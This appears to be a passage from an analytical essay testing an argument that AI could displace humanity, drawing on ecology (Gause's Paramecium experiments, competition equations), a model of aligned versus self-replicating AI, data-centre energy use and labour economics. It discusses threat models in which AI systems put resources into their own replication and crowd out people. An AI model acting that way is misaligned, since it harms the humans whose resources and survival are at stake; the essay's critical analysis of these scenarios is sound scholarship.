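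The timing supports him too. Human brains have been about their current size for something like 200,000 years, but most human power over the planet is recent, so brain growth doesn't explain it. People and their livestock, for example, have come to outweigh wild mammals only since the 1850s.

One can reply that culture requires intelligence. Chimpanzees raised in human homes did not learn to read. Language, imitation and teaching are mental abilities, so Henrich's account may correct premise 1 rather than compete with it. On the corrected version, humans are dominant because they are intelligent enough to build on what others have learned, and most of the rest of their advantage comes from accumulated knowledge. I find no reason in the comparative studies to prefer the original version.

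If humans became dominant through accumulated knowledge and cooperation rather than individual brilliance, large numbers of ordinary machines might be enough to displace them, even if no single machine were far cleverer than any person. AI systems start with much of human culture because developers train them on what people have written. A person needs twenty years to become a surgeon and can't transfer the skill directly to anyone else, but a developer can give every copy of a system what one version has learned. Copies can also work together, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in the July attack on Hugging Face.

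The comparison has limits. Henrich's collective brain depends on people who know different things and make different mistakes, but a thousand copies of one system may share blind spots. Much of human culture also consists of institutions, such as courts, armies and banks, and a machine doesn't acquire these by reading about them. People would have to grant it access, or it would have to get in by force or deception. Humans would also still have all their accumulated knowledge when they faced the machines, and probably other machines on their side.

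### The Neanderthals

Neither explanation easily accounts for the extinction of the Neanderthals. They had brains as large as ours, made complex tools, used fire and hunted large animals. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Little evidence supports Bostrom's suggestion, in his remark about the off switch, that they lost to a cleverer opponent.

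Competition is one explanation. Modern humans hunted the same animals in the same places, and a modest advantage in weapons, clothing or trade between groups could have decided the outcome over a hundred generations. It is very hard to tell from stone tools and bones whether that advantage came from better brains or from larger networks of people.

Neanderthals may also have been too few to last. Genetic evidence suggests that only a few thousand were breeding at any time, and the parents of one woman from the Altai mountains in Siberia were as closely related as half-siblings. Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated small Neanderthal populations in 2019 and found that inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and bad luck could have driven them extinct within 10,000 years, without any competition from modern humans. The simulation shows only that this was possible, and it would make it something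 of a coincidence that Neanderthals disappeared around the time modern humans spread into their territory.

Interbreeding may also help explain why the Neanderthals disappeared. Most people with ancestry outside Africa get around 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, which shows that the two groups had children together. A small population that mixes with a much larger one can vanish as a separate group without being defeated. Machines and people can't interbreed, although Altman presumably has something similar in mind when he proposes that they merge.

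These explanations are compatible, and more than one is probably true. If the Neanderthals disappeared mainly because of small numbers or interbreeding, they are no evidence for premise 1. If a slight mental advantage was enough to displace them, the case supports premise 1 rather strongly and suggests that machines would not have to be vastly more intelligent than people to displace us.

### Whether only a very large gap matters

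Defenders of premise 1 answer most of the counter-examples by arguing that differences in intelligence among animals are usually too small to outweigh size, speed or fast breeding. A deer that is slightly cleverer than other deer has only a small advantage. But humans, they say, are so far ahead of every other animal in intelligence that these other traits hardly matter, and superintelligent machines would be as far ahead of humans.

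This explains why the comparative studies find such weak effects. Sol's group compared each species with others of its order, so a deer's brain counted as large only by the standards of deer, cattle, pigs and their relatives. That comparison could not show the effect of a gap like the one between people and deer. Elephants and moths are harder to explain this way, because the gap between them is already huge. Defenders of the reply would have to say that the size of a gap matters less than whether the smarter species can make plans, build tools and pass on what it learns, and that intelligence brings power only once a species can do these things.

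That may well be true, but only one living species has passed that point. Humans differ from other animals in many ways, including language, hands, cooking and the ability to cooperate with strangers, and one case is not enough to tell how much each contributed or what would happen at higher levels of intelligence. Doubling intelligence might bring another leap in power or only a small gain, since even a superb planner has to wait for experiments, factories and other people.

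The single case of humans still provides some evidence, because people can trace how humans prevail over rhinos, and foresight and tools contribute to nearly every step. It is reasonable to expect that a machine with more of both would prevail more often.

Among human groups, however, a large difference in power can evidently arise without any difference in intelligence. Spain conquered the Aztec Empire with the help of steel, ships, horses and tens of thousands of local allies, though the Spanish had no larger brains than the Aztecs. Smallpox also helped them, killing more people than Spanish soldiers did.

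Another weakness of the comparison with gorillas is that humans, unlike gorillas, have passed the point at which a species can plan together and build on what it knows. Humans can notice a rival, discuss it and prepare for it years in advance. How much that would help depends on whether there is a second such point, as far beyond humans as language is beyond gorillas, and nobody has any evidence either way. If there isn't one, the comparison between a strong country and a weak one fits better.

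## How competition for a resource eliminates a species

Premise 2 is that competition for resources, above all energy, decides which species last. Under the narrower ecological principle of competitive exclusion, two species limited by the same resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely in a stable environment. People who apply this principle to machines sometimes overlook its conditions. *The Limits to AIs*, a blog post the chemist Ugo Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, starts from an experiment on single-celled organisms and arrives at an Earth covered in solar panels, on which nothing biological could survive. (Bardi thinks the machines would more likely move to space.) The experiment is good, but it supports a much weaker conclusion.

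### Two species in a test tube

The Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew two pond organisms together, *Paramecium aurelia* and the larger *Paramecium caudatum*, in an experiment described in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He put 20 of each into a small tube of salt solution with bacteria that served as food but could not multiply there. Every day he spun the tube in a centrifuge to sink the organisms, drew off the old liquid and added fresh food to keep the supply constant. He also removed a tenth of the contents each day, counted the organisms in it and destroyed the sample.

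Each species grew to a steady level when kept alone and stayed near it. When the two were kept together, both grew while there was food to spare, which lasted until the fifth day in the tubes with the least food. After that, one species could increase only if the other declined, and *P. caudatum* dwindled until it disappeared.

In Gause's experiments, *Paramecium aurelia* grown alone reached a total volume of 105 units, while *P. caudatum* grown alone on the same food supply reached only 64, so a given volume of *P. caudatum* used about 1.64 times as much food. On the fifth day, tubes containing both species held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. Together they were eating almost exactly as much as a full population of *P. aurelia* would, since 65 + 25 × 1.64 = 106.

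By these figures, the two species might have stayed in that mixture if nothing had disturbed them. But Gause destroyed a tenth of the organisms every day, which made room for new ones, and *P. aurelia* multiplied faster (its growth rate was 1.12 a day, against 0.79 for *P. caudatum*). Each time, it regained what it had lost and took some of the other's share. *P. caudatum* disappeared because it was slower to replace these routine losses, though neither species attacked the other.

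Which of the two species competes better depends on the conditions, and a change in them could reverse the advantage. The bacteria in these tubes gave off waste that held *P. caudatum* back, and without those bacteria it grew faster than *P. aurelia*. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, concluded that *P. caudatum* has the advantage when rapid use of food matters most, and *P. aurelia* has it when resistance to waste products does.

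Gause also found a pair in which both species survived, and published it a year after the book. As Gause, in *The Principles of Biocoenology*, describes it, *P. aurelia* fed more on bacteria floating in the upper part of the liquid, while *Paramecium bursaria* fed more on yeast that had settled at the bottom. Both could live anywhere in the tube. Within limits, the mixture even returned to the same proportions after a disturbance. *P. caudatum*, the loser of the earlier contest, could also live alongside *P. bursaria*, according to a textbook figure, Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*

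Ecologists call the resources and conditions on which a species lives its niche, and a fairly small difference in niche was enough for coexistence here. Later researchers found that *P. bursaria* also coexists with its competitors because it carries green algae inside its body, which make sugars from sunlight. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* describes an experiment in which *P. bursaria*, when it had its algae, coexisted with competitors that ate the same bacteria. Without the algae, one species drove out the other. So two species can share a food supply if one of them has another source of energy.

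Gause warned against applying his result directly to nature. His tubes offered a single niche, but a lake or a forest offers many, and a species that loses in one may win in another. Bardi gives the treeline as an example. Trees shade out grass on the lower slopes of a mountain, but grass grows on the upper slopes without competition from trees.

### The competition equations

Gause was testing equations that the American mathematician Alfred Lotka and the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra had developed independently. For two species, they are:

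dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each species, and dN/dt is how fast a number is changing. The growth rate r is how fast a species multiplies when it has plenty of room. The carrying capacity K is the number that the environment can support when the other species is absent. The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much one member of species 2 slows the growth of species 1, compared with one more member of species 1. At 1, the two have the same effect, and at 0.5, the member of species 2 has half as much. The coefficient α₂₁ measures the effect of species 1 on species 2 in the same way.

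Suppose that the environment could support 100 of species 1 or 150 of species 2, and that both coefficients are 1. Whether each species grows or shrinks then depends only on the total population of the two. Species 1 shrinks whenever the total is above 100, but species 2 keeps growing until the total reaches 150. Species 1 therefore falls to zero and species 2 settles at 150. This happens even if species 1 multiplies faster and starts with a large majority.

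If the two species ate partly different food, both coefficients might be 0.5. Species 1 would then stop growing when N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 100, and species 2 when N₂ + 0.5N₁ = 150. Both conditions hold at about 33 of species 1 and 133 of species 2. The total of about 167 is more than either species could reach alone, because together they use more of the available food.

Species 1 coexists with species 2 here, but at only a third of the numbers it would have had alone. If both coefficients rise to 0.6, its population falls to about 16, and it disappears once α₁₂ reaches K₁/K₂, which is two-thirds here. So even if humans and machines could coexist, there might not be many humans left.

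If both coefficients are 2, members of each species limit the growth of the other species more than that of their own. Whichever species is well enough established at the start then keeps the other out. This would favor humans, who start with nearly everything, but only while the coefficients stayed the same.

### Who can live on the least

The competition equations don't specify what the species compete for. The ecologist David Tilman put the resource itself into the model in the early 1980s, and a simple rule came out: the species that can persist on the lowest level of the resource wins. Ecologists write this level as R*. It is the level at which a population's growth just balances its deaths:

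R* = Km / (μ − m)

Here μ is the species' maximum growth rate when the resource is abundant, and m is its death rate. K, which earlier stood for the carrying capacity, is now the resource level at which the species grows at half its maximum rate, so a species with a low K copes well with scarcity. The formula comes from setting growth, μR / (K + R), equal to deaths, m, and solving for R.

For example, a slow grower with μ = 1, K = 10 and m = 0.1 has an R* of 10 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. A fast grower with μ = 2, K = 40 and the same death rate has an R* of 40 × 0.1 / 1.9, or about 2.1. The fast grower multiplies faster while the resource is above 20, but the slow grower has the higher growth rate below that level. At about 2.1 the fast grower stops growing, while the slow grower can still increase and keeps drawing the resource down towards 1.1. The fast grower can't replace its dead at that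 level, so it disappears despite any early lead.

Course notes on *Competition* derive the same rule. It usually holds regardless of which species starts with more members or how many species compete. In a simulation in *Competition for resources*, a few members of one species took over from a large established population of another. Wolkowicz, Ballyk and Daoussis (1995), in *Interaction in a Chemostat*, treat it as well known that when any number of microbe populations compete for one essential nutrient in a steadily supplied vessel, standard models predict at most one survivor. More species can survive if there are more nutrients and each species is best suited to a different one, according to *Metabolic ecology of microbiomes*, a review of microbial communities. The rule also has some experimental support, since the outcomes of the experiment with *P. bursaria* and its algae agreed with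 predictions based on the resource levels that each species left when it grew alone.

None of these equations contains a term for intelligence. Intelligence helps a species only if it changes one of the parameters. An intelligent species might get food that is hard to find (a lower K in Tilman's formula), avoid accidents and predators (a lower m) or switch to food its rivals don't eat (a lower α). A large brain can also make the parameters worse. In mammals, it slows reproduction.

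The equations also treat the parameters and the supply as fixed, which is reasonable for *Paramecium* but much less so for people. Farmers have raised the human carrying capacity many times over by irrigating, fertilising and breeding better crops. If either people or machines can build more power stations, the supply of electricity isn't fixed either. The competition could still end badly for people if machines used up new supplies as fast as anyone created them.

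*Paramecium* competing for bacteria also have no system of ownership. A law that reserved some land and electricity for people would act rather like a separate niche, because machines couldn't reduce that part of the supply however efficient they were. The protection would last only as long as someone could enforce the law, so the argument from resources eventually depends on who has the power to do that.

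### Lotka's energy principle

Premise 2 treats energy as special, an idea that also goes back to Lotka. In two 1922 papers, he proposed that natural selection favours organisms that are better at capturing energy and using it to survive and reproduce. He argued that selection should therefore tend to increase the total flow of energy through living things, as long as some energy remains unused. For example, a plant that can grow on bare rock uses sunlight that nothing else was using.

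According to Lotka, organisms that use energy economically have the advantage when the supply is limited, but those that open up new sources can also win when the supply can expand. In a competition involving machines, whoever got the most out of each unit of electricity would have the advantage if electricity were scarce, while plenty of unused sunlight would give an advantage to whoever built solar panels fastest.

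The ecologist Howard Odum later developed the proposal into what he called the maximum power principle, and suggested that it might rank as a law of thermodynamics. Most biologists do not accept it as a general law. Standard evolutionary theory measures success by surviving offspring, and capturing more energy is only one way to leave more of them. Sloths do well with very slow metabolisms, and many bacteria survive harsh conditions by shutting down almost completely. The principle is also hard to test, because someone can usually find a measure of power, or a timescale, on which the survivors come out ahead. However, the ecologist John DeLong reported in 2008 that it correctly predicted the outcomes of published laboratory experiments on competition between pairs of species.

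Lotka's principle is best read as a tendency. It makes premise 2 plausible where two groups depend on the same energy and neither has much other advantage. It doesn't show that whoever uses the most energy outlasts everyone else. People in a rich country use many times as much energy per head as people in a poor one, but it doesn't follow that the rich country's people will outlast the poor country's.

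### How often competition has caused extinctions

When two species compete for the same resource in a test tube, one routinely eliminates the other. In nature, competition often shrinks a species' range or numbers, but it has rarely been the sole cause of a documented extinction. Predators, hunters and habitat destruction have caused far more extinctions.

Introduced species provide the clearest comparison between predation and competition, because people often know when they arrived. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and ate most of the island's native forest bird species to extinction. New Zealand has about 2,000 introduced plant species growing wild, roughly as many as its native ones, yet only a handful of the native plants have died out. Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reviewed island extinctions in 2008 and found that introduced predators had wiped out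 many native animals, while competition from introduced plants had eliminated few native plants. They cautioned that plants can take a very long time to die out, so some losses may still be to come.

The decline of Britain's red squirrel shows how hard it is to separate competition from other causes. The larger grey squirrel, which people brought from North America in the 1870s, has replaced it across most of England and Wales. The two compete for food, and greys are better at digesting acorns. Greys also carry a virus that rarely harms them but usually kills reds, which speeds up the replacement considerably. The red squirrel survives in parts of Scotland, on some islands and across much of Europe and Asia, partly in conifer forests where greys do less well.

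Competition seldom eliminates a species, probably because the losing species usually has somewhere to retreat to and its rival has no reason to follow. By contrast, a predator with other things to eat can keep killing a rare species until none are left.

A defender of premise 2 can reasonably reply that habitat loss is a form of competition for resources. Ecologists record the clearing of a forest for cattle as habitat loss, but the farmers have taken the land, water and sunlight that the forest's inhabitants lived on. If that counts as competition, then competition is among the leading causes of extinction. The 2019 global assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, ranked changes in the use of land and sea as the largest direct cause of nature's decline, ahead of hunting, fishing and logging.

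The reply makes premise 2 more plausible, but it replaces competition for a shared resource with habitat conversion. Gorillas and farmers don't eat the same food, but a small difference in diet doesn't protect gorillas when people convert the whole forest to another use. This version is worse than Gause's for humans facing machines, because having their own niche wouldn't protect humans if machines could rebuild the environment. But it requires that machines be able to do this and have a reason to, and neither follows from the equations.

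### A model of humans and AI

In November 2026, two researchers at MIT published a formal model of human and machine populations that affect each other's growth. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count AI systems in units of computing power, each enough to run one copy of a standard model. In each cycle of training and deployment, a unit acts in one of two ways. It can provide a service to humans at some cost to its own replication, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or it can put everything into replication, which they call self-directed. They assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow and that self-directed activity makes it shrink:

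human growth rate = γ + Λ × [f × β₊ − (1 − f) × β₋]

Here γ is the rate at which humans would grow without AI, f is the share of AI activity that is aligned, β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity, and β₋ is the harm of self-directed activity. Λ is humans' exposure to AI, which rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to them.

When AI is rare, humans grow whatever it does. As it becomes more abundant, Λ approaches its upper limit, Λ∞, and humans keep growing only if the aligned share is above a threshold:

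required share = (β₋ − γ/Λ∞) / (β₊ + β₋)

If exposure has no upper limit, the term with γ drops out, and the threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. At least half of AI activity has to be aligned if the harm and benefit are equal, and at least a third if the benefit is twice the harm. Below the threshold, human numbers eventually fall to zero even if some AI systems help people throughout, provided that the AI population can outgrow the human population without human help.

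Lo and Zhao then ask whether natural selection among AI systems would produce enough alignment. In their model, alignment can benefit a system because a failure sometimes hits all the systems that share the same technology at once, and humans preferentially restore the ones that have helped them. Without further rewards, the aligned share that selection favours can't exceed the probability of such a failure divided by the fraction of its resources a system uses to help humans. If failures occur in 2% of cycles and helping takes 10% of a system's resources, the limit is 20%, below both thresholds above. The share falls further if humans misjudge which systems helped them or the systems can repair themselves.

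The result changes if AI systems cannot recover from failures without people. Human numbers then can't fall to zero, because fewer people restore fewer systems, and the AI population shrinks as more systems fail. This partly supports Butler's idea that machines would have reason to look after the people they depended on, but dependence in the model only keeps humans in existence and doesn't ensure that they flourish.

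In intermediate cases, chance matters a good deal. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, in which AI could partly repair itself and a larger human population could offer more help. In 52% of them, alignment passed the required level within ten human generations, after which the human population kept growing. In one run where humans declined, the main difference from a successful run was that the first human generation saw one AI failure instead of five. With fewer failures, AI multiplied before alignment could reach the required level.

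Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters and found enough alignment in only 2.4% of them. They caution against reading this as a 2.4% chance of human survival. They chose the ranges for illustration, and nobody has good data on several of the parameters. The figure rises to 36.4% when humans also reward helpful systems in normal times with a fifth of what those systems would otherwise earn, and to 99.7% when four of the parameter assumptions become more favourable together.

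The model's main limitation for premise 2 is that it contains no resource for people and machines to compete over. Humans and AI can both grow without limit in it, whereas the species in Gause's tubes competed for bacteria. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they do not derive AI's effects on human growth from production, consumption or the allocation of resources. They also leave out machines that plan ahead and most of the institutions through which people would respond.

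The harm from self-directed AI, β₋, is therefore an assumption. The model shows how much help humans would need to offset a given amount of harm, but not whether machines would cause that harm by using up resources people need. Estimating the harm would require working out how much land, water and electricity machines would take, and how much of that people could replace.

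## Whether machines and people would compete for the same energy

Premise 3 is that machines will need the same resources as people. Data centres already use electricity, land and water that people could put to other uses. Some critics argue that AI does not compete with people at all, because people supply it with these resources.

### Machines that depend on people

Richards and colleagues argue that AI can't compete with people for energy, raw materials or chips while people provide all of them. Without people, AI systems couldn't maintain themselves. A superintelligent machine would presumably recognise this and want to preserve humanity, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. Richards and colleagues therefore consider mutualism, a relation that benefits both sides, far more likely than competition.

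They also describe what would have to change before a superintelligent machine might decide that people were superfluous. Machines would need to take over mining, global shipping and the trade in precious metals. They would also have to build and maintain power plants, chip factories, data centres and internet cables, and run all the logistics in between. Each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene, and there would be plenty of time to do so, because robotics advances more slowly than software.

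None of these industries ran without people in late 2026, though some had automated a good deal of routine work. Iron-ore mines in Western Australia use driverless trucks and trains, which staff supervise from Perth, about 1,500 km away. In chip factories, overhead carriers move silicon wafers between machines, but engineers and technicians keep the machines running. Construction and repair are much less automated. Electricians still wire data centres by hand, and ships' crews haul up broken undersea cables to mend them.

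Richards and his co-authors are right about the present, but they themselves say that AI depends on people "for now". Companies have a commercial reason to automate every item on the list, and a mining company can buy driverless trucks without considering the future of humanity. A checkpoint helps only if someone there has both the power and a reason to stop the process. Machines might not even need to take over every item, because anyone who controls enough money can pay people to do the rest.

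The comparison with plants is also only partly reassuring. People depend on plants for oxygen but have still cleared about a third of the world's forests since the last ice age. Needing plants in general doesn't protect any particular forest. Machines that depended on miners and electricians would have reason to look after those workers and the people who feed and train them, but that might leave out much of humanity.

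Machines can compete with people for energy even when people supply it. When farmers give land to cattle, wild animals lose that land. Similarly, people can lose electricity to AI systems that other people own.

### How much energy each side uses

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) That covers all data centres, and AI accounts for only part of it. The energy in humanity's food is a useful comparison. At 2,500 kcal a day for each of 8.2 billion people, it comes to:

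2,500 kcal × 0.001163 kWh per kcal ≈ 2.9 kWh per person per day

2.9 kWh × 365 days × 8.2 billion people ≈ 8,700 TWh a year

Data centres therefore used about an eighteenth as much energy as people ate. Sunlight supplies vastly more than either. Above the atmosphere, it delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces the sun, and the Earth, seen from the sun, is a disc with a radius of about 6,400 km:

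1,360 W/m² × π × (6,400,000 m)² ≈ 175,000 terawatts

175,000 terawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 1.5 billion TWh a year

The Earth reflects about 30% of incoming sunlight back into space, but the remainder is still more than 100,000 times the energy in humanity's food. If the electricity use of data centres doubled every five years, it would pass the energy in food after about 21 years and match all the sunlight that reaches the planet after more than a century.

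Despite these totals, people and machines could compete for land, because both need it to turn sunlight into a form they can use, whether food or electricity. Solar panels do this far more efficiently than crops. A very sunny site receives an average of about 200 watts per square metre, counting nights and clouds, and a panel converts about a fifth of that into electricity. At that rate, 25,000 km² of panels, roughly the area of Sicily, would generate as much energy as all of humanity's food contains. Farmers use about 16 million km² of cropland to grow that food, along with animal feed and fibre, and they also use a large area of pasture.

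Machines could meet large energy needs from a small share of the world's land, even allowing for the gaps between solar panels. But a hectare that feeds a few people could power many machines, so the machines' owners could often pay more for it. Solar developers in the United States already tend to offer farmers several times the usual rent for cropland.

Electricity grids are likely to run short of capacity long before land runs short. A data centre can be built in a year or two, while new transmission lines often take a decade. When demand grows faster than power stations and lines, prices rise for everyone on the grid, or someone has to decide who gets connected.

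### The Texas pause

Texas had to make that decision in 2026. Companies had asked to connect projects that would together draw 474 gigawatts (GW), about 90% of it for data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The state's grid has never supplied much more than 90 GW at once. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all the data centres in the queue and stopped approvals until the audit was finished. In September, he also halted their environmental permits.

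Much of the queue was speculative. Requests for data centres alone were nearly eight times the average power use of all the world's data centres in 2025. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the grid operator later excluded 373 projects, totalling about 302 GW, from its first group study of large power users and put only 66 GW in the top tier. The head of the state's utility commission had said in June that much of the load "will not actually come here".

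Both Democratic and Republican residents feared an unstable grid, pollution from new gas-fuelled generators and heavy water use in a drought-prone state (*Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, the Texas Tribune's account in La Nación). On 3 November, Abbott lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. It is unclear how many votes the data centres influenced.

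Richards and his co-authors could fairly claim Texas as one of their checkpoints. They wrote in 2023 that "data centers do not build themselves", and in Texas the state government refused to connect them. But the checkpoint was only partly effective. The state began issuing permits again in mid-November, before the auditors had reported, and SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended. A company that builds its own generators can avoid part of the problem, though it still needs land, fuel and usually a permit.

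This dispute was entirely between people, and the companies wanted electricity for machines because they expected customers to pay for what the machines do. Competition for energy can therefore begin well before any machine has goals of its own, and people may settle it through prices rather than audits.

### Why weaker parties can gain from trade

People might still earn a good living even if machines became better than them at every job. The usual argument for this is comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other things to do so than other producers would. Even someone who is worse than everyone else at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

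Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, first published in 2024, applies this to AI. In his example, an hour-long appointment is worth $1,000 with an AI doctor and $200 with a human doctor, but the same computing power could produce $2,000 of electrical engineering. If the AI sees the patient, society gains $1,000 of medicine but gives up $2,000 of engineering. Society does better if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, for a total of $2,200.

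The example depends on computing power being scarce. Critics often tell Smith that it will become so cheap that scarcity no longer matters. He replies that cheaper AI makes society richer, which raises demand for the most valuable things AI can do, so using it for anything else still means giving up a lot of value. Someone still has to choose where to use computing power, however much there is.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. In the model, workers' total income rises when AI arrives, although the gains go to the people with the most or the least knowledge. If total wages fell instead, employers could make a profit by bringing back the firms that existed before AI and staffing them at the lower wages. Competition for workers would then push wages up again.

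This reasoning assumes that the old firms could still operate at their old costs. The model leaves out land and energy, and if machines made either much more expensive, the old firms might lose money even at lower wages. Smith acknowledges that his argument has the same weakness. Only AI needs computing power, but people and AI both need energy. If the owners of AI could turn any amount of energy into more computing power, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or even food.

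Smith thinks this unlikely, partly because chips are hard to make. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, so a shortage of factories may limit AI before a shortage of energy does. When he reposted the essay two years later, he added that it could be read as a case for laws that keep data centres from taking too much energy and land, which puts him closer to his critics than the essay's title suggests.

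### When a wage doesn't cover the cost of living

At given prices, trading leaves each side better off than not trading, but it doesn't ensure that either side can afford to live. The economist Anton Korinek (2021) explains that if machines can replace a worker, competition limits her wage to what the machines cost to use, which may be less than she needs to survive.

Suppose that a machine can do everything a particular worker does in a day. It uses 20 kWh of electricity a day, about as much as one powerful AI chip with its cooling, and the hardware costs $100 a day to rent. No employer will pay the worker more than the machine costs, so her daily wage can't exceed $100 plus the price of 20 kWh. She needs 50 kWh a day to live, slightly less than the current world average, including the energy used to grow her food, heat her home and make the things she buys. For simplicity, suppose she has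 no other expenses.

| Hardware rental per day | Price of 1 kWh | Highest possible wage | Cost of 50 kWh | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.10 | $102 | $5 | $97 |
| $100 | $5.00 | $200 | $250 | −$50 |
| $10 | $0.10 | $12 | $5 | $7 |
| $10 | $0.50 | $20 | $25 | −$5 |

At $5 per kWh, using the machine costs $200, of which $100 is for hardware and $100 is for energy. An employer who pays the worker $195 instead saves $5, and she still gains by working. But even $200 would buy her only 40 kWh, which is not enough to live on.

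The energy price at which this happens depends on what the hardware costs to rent. If the rental is $100, the wage falls short once energy costs more than $3.33 per kWh, which is more than thirty times the cheapest price in the table. If the rental is $10, the limit is 33 cents, which households in some European countries have already paid. The rental reflects the hardware's other possible uses, so Smith is in effect predicting that it will stay high. If hardware became almost free, the wage would fall short at almost any energy price, because the worker needs more energy to live than the machine uses to do her job. If the machine used more than 50 kWh to do her job, her wage would never fall short.

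*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2018) studies an economy in which machines can do the same work as people. At first, extra machine workers lower wages and raise the return on capital, such as buildings and equipment. If investors then build enough new capital, wages can recover. But if production also requires something in fixed supply, such as land, wages eventually fall and its owners take the gains.

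According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), land was the scarce resource for most of human history, until the Industrial Revolution, and populations grew until an extra worker produced only enough to survive. Labour later became the bottleneck, and wages rose with output. Machines that replace labour could make land and energy the bottleneck again, which Korinek and Stiglitz call a "Malthusian destiny", after the economist Thomas Malthus.

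Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, also models humans and machines as two populations that share a fixed supply of a resource such as land or energy. Each population uses part of what the economy produces to maintain itself and grow. This is close to Gause's experiment on competitive exclusion, with the important difference that people can change the rules of an economy.

Korinek and Stiglitz propose taxing landowners' windfall and giving the money to workers. This wouldn't shrink the economy, because a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land. Total output rises in their model, so people would be poor only if the gains weren't shared. Smith expects most governments to step in before people starve, although he gives examples of markets that sent local resources to distant buyers. Farming companies use most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby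 households short, and crops grown for sale are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are less confident about governments in *Gradual Disempowerment*. States look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers and taxpayers, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to do so. They describe an extreme case in which the economy grows while land, energy and raw materials become so expensive that people struggle to meet basic needs. Texans could vote out a governor in 2026, but they also had bargaining power because they still did most of the work in Texas. No economic model can settle whether votes would be enough without that bargaining power, which is probably the most important uncertainty in the economic dispute.

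### What happened to working horses

Horses are the usual test case, because machines replaced most of their labour. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules during the First World War and about 3 million by 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had spread. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things and could still do useful work in 1950, but on most farms that work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

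The cost of keeping horses included the resources they used. Around 1915, about a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules, and tractors freed that land for other crops. Smith puts more weight on city land for stables and the time people spent caring for horses, since food was becoming cheaper. People found more profitable uses for the land and labor that horses required. Dillon concludes in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that "no iron law of economics" guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

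Earlier machines had been good for horses. Railways took over long-distance transport in the nineteenth century, but horses still had to haul goods to and from the station, and their numbers went up. Someone writing in 1900 could have pointed to decades of evidence that machines create work for horses. Economists who point out that automation has so far raised human wages are in a similar position. Automation may well keep raising wages for the next few decades, but the record can't show what happens once machines can do the remaining tasks too.

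The comparison with horses also fails because humans have property and political power, and decide for themselves whether to have children. Horses didn't own the land that grew their feed, and they couldn't vote, strike or invest in tractor companies. Their owners decided how many foals to breed, so numbers could fall just because people didn't replace old animals. The decline of horses shows that comparative advantage alone doesn't protect a population, but it doesn't show how much the other protections would help humans.

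Several million horses live in the United States today, mostly because people enjoy riding them. Many are probably better fed than their working ancestors were, but they have no control over how many horses there will be.

### Sunlight and space

Trade protects people only if the stronger side can't do better by taking what they have. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts comparative advantage and gives an example in which a less productive country gains by trading hot dogs for buns. But he points out that Europeans didn't always find it more profitable to trade with Native Americans than to take their land. Superintelligent machines might likewise get more from sunlit land than its inhabitants could offer in exchange for keeping it.

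Yudkowsky disputes the view that machines would have no use for the Earth because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sun's light, so a machine that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would lose only that share of its energy by leaving a gap for us. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to hand it over.

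The comparison counters arguments that rely on size alone, but it also shows how little goodwill people would need from machines. Yudkowsky estimates that keeping every human body running would take 800 GW, at 100 watts per person, a minute fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A machine that cared even slightly about people could spare that much. The dispute about sunlight therefore depends on what the machines would want, which is the subject of premise 4.

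Bardi has a more specific reason to expect that machines would leave the Earth alone. A solar panel in orbit can receive 1,360 watts per square metre without nights or clouds, compared with about 200 at the best sites on the ground. He estimates the practical advantage of orbit at ten to fifteen times. Machines would have to shed waste heat and protect their circuits from radiation, but he thinks engineers can solve both problems. The Moon and the asteroids could supply many of the minerals. On the ground, the best places for solar panels are deserts, where few people live, while 30% to 40% of ice-free land is poor for panels but reasonably good for people.

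If he is right, people and machines would have different niches, like trees and the grass that grows above the treeline. But trees don't compete with that grass because they can't grow there, whereas solar panels do work in cloudy countries, only less well. Machines that had spread into space could still use the Earth's surface, just as people who moved to cities kept using the countryside.

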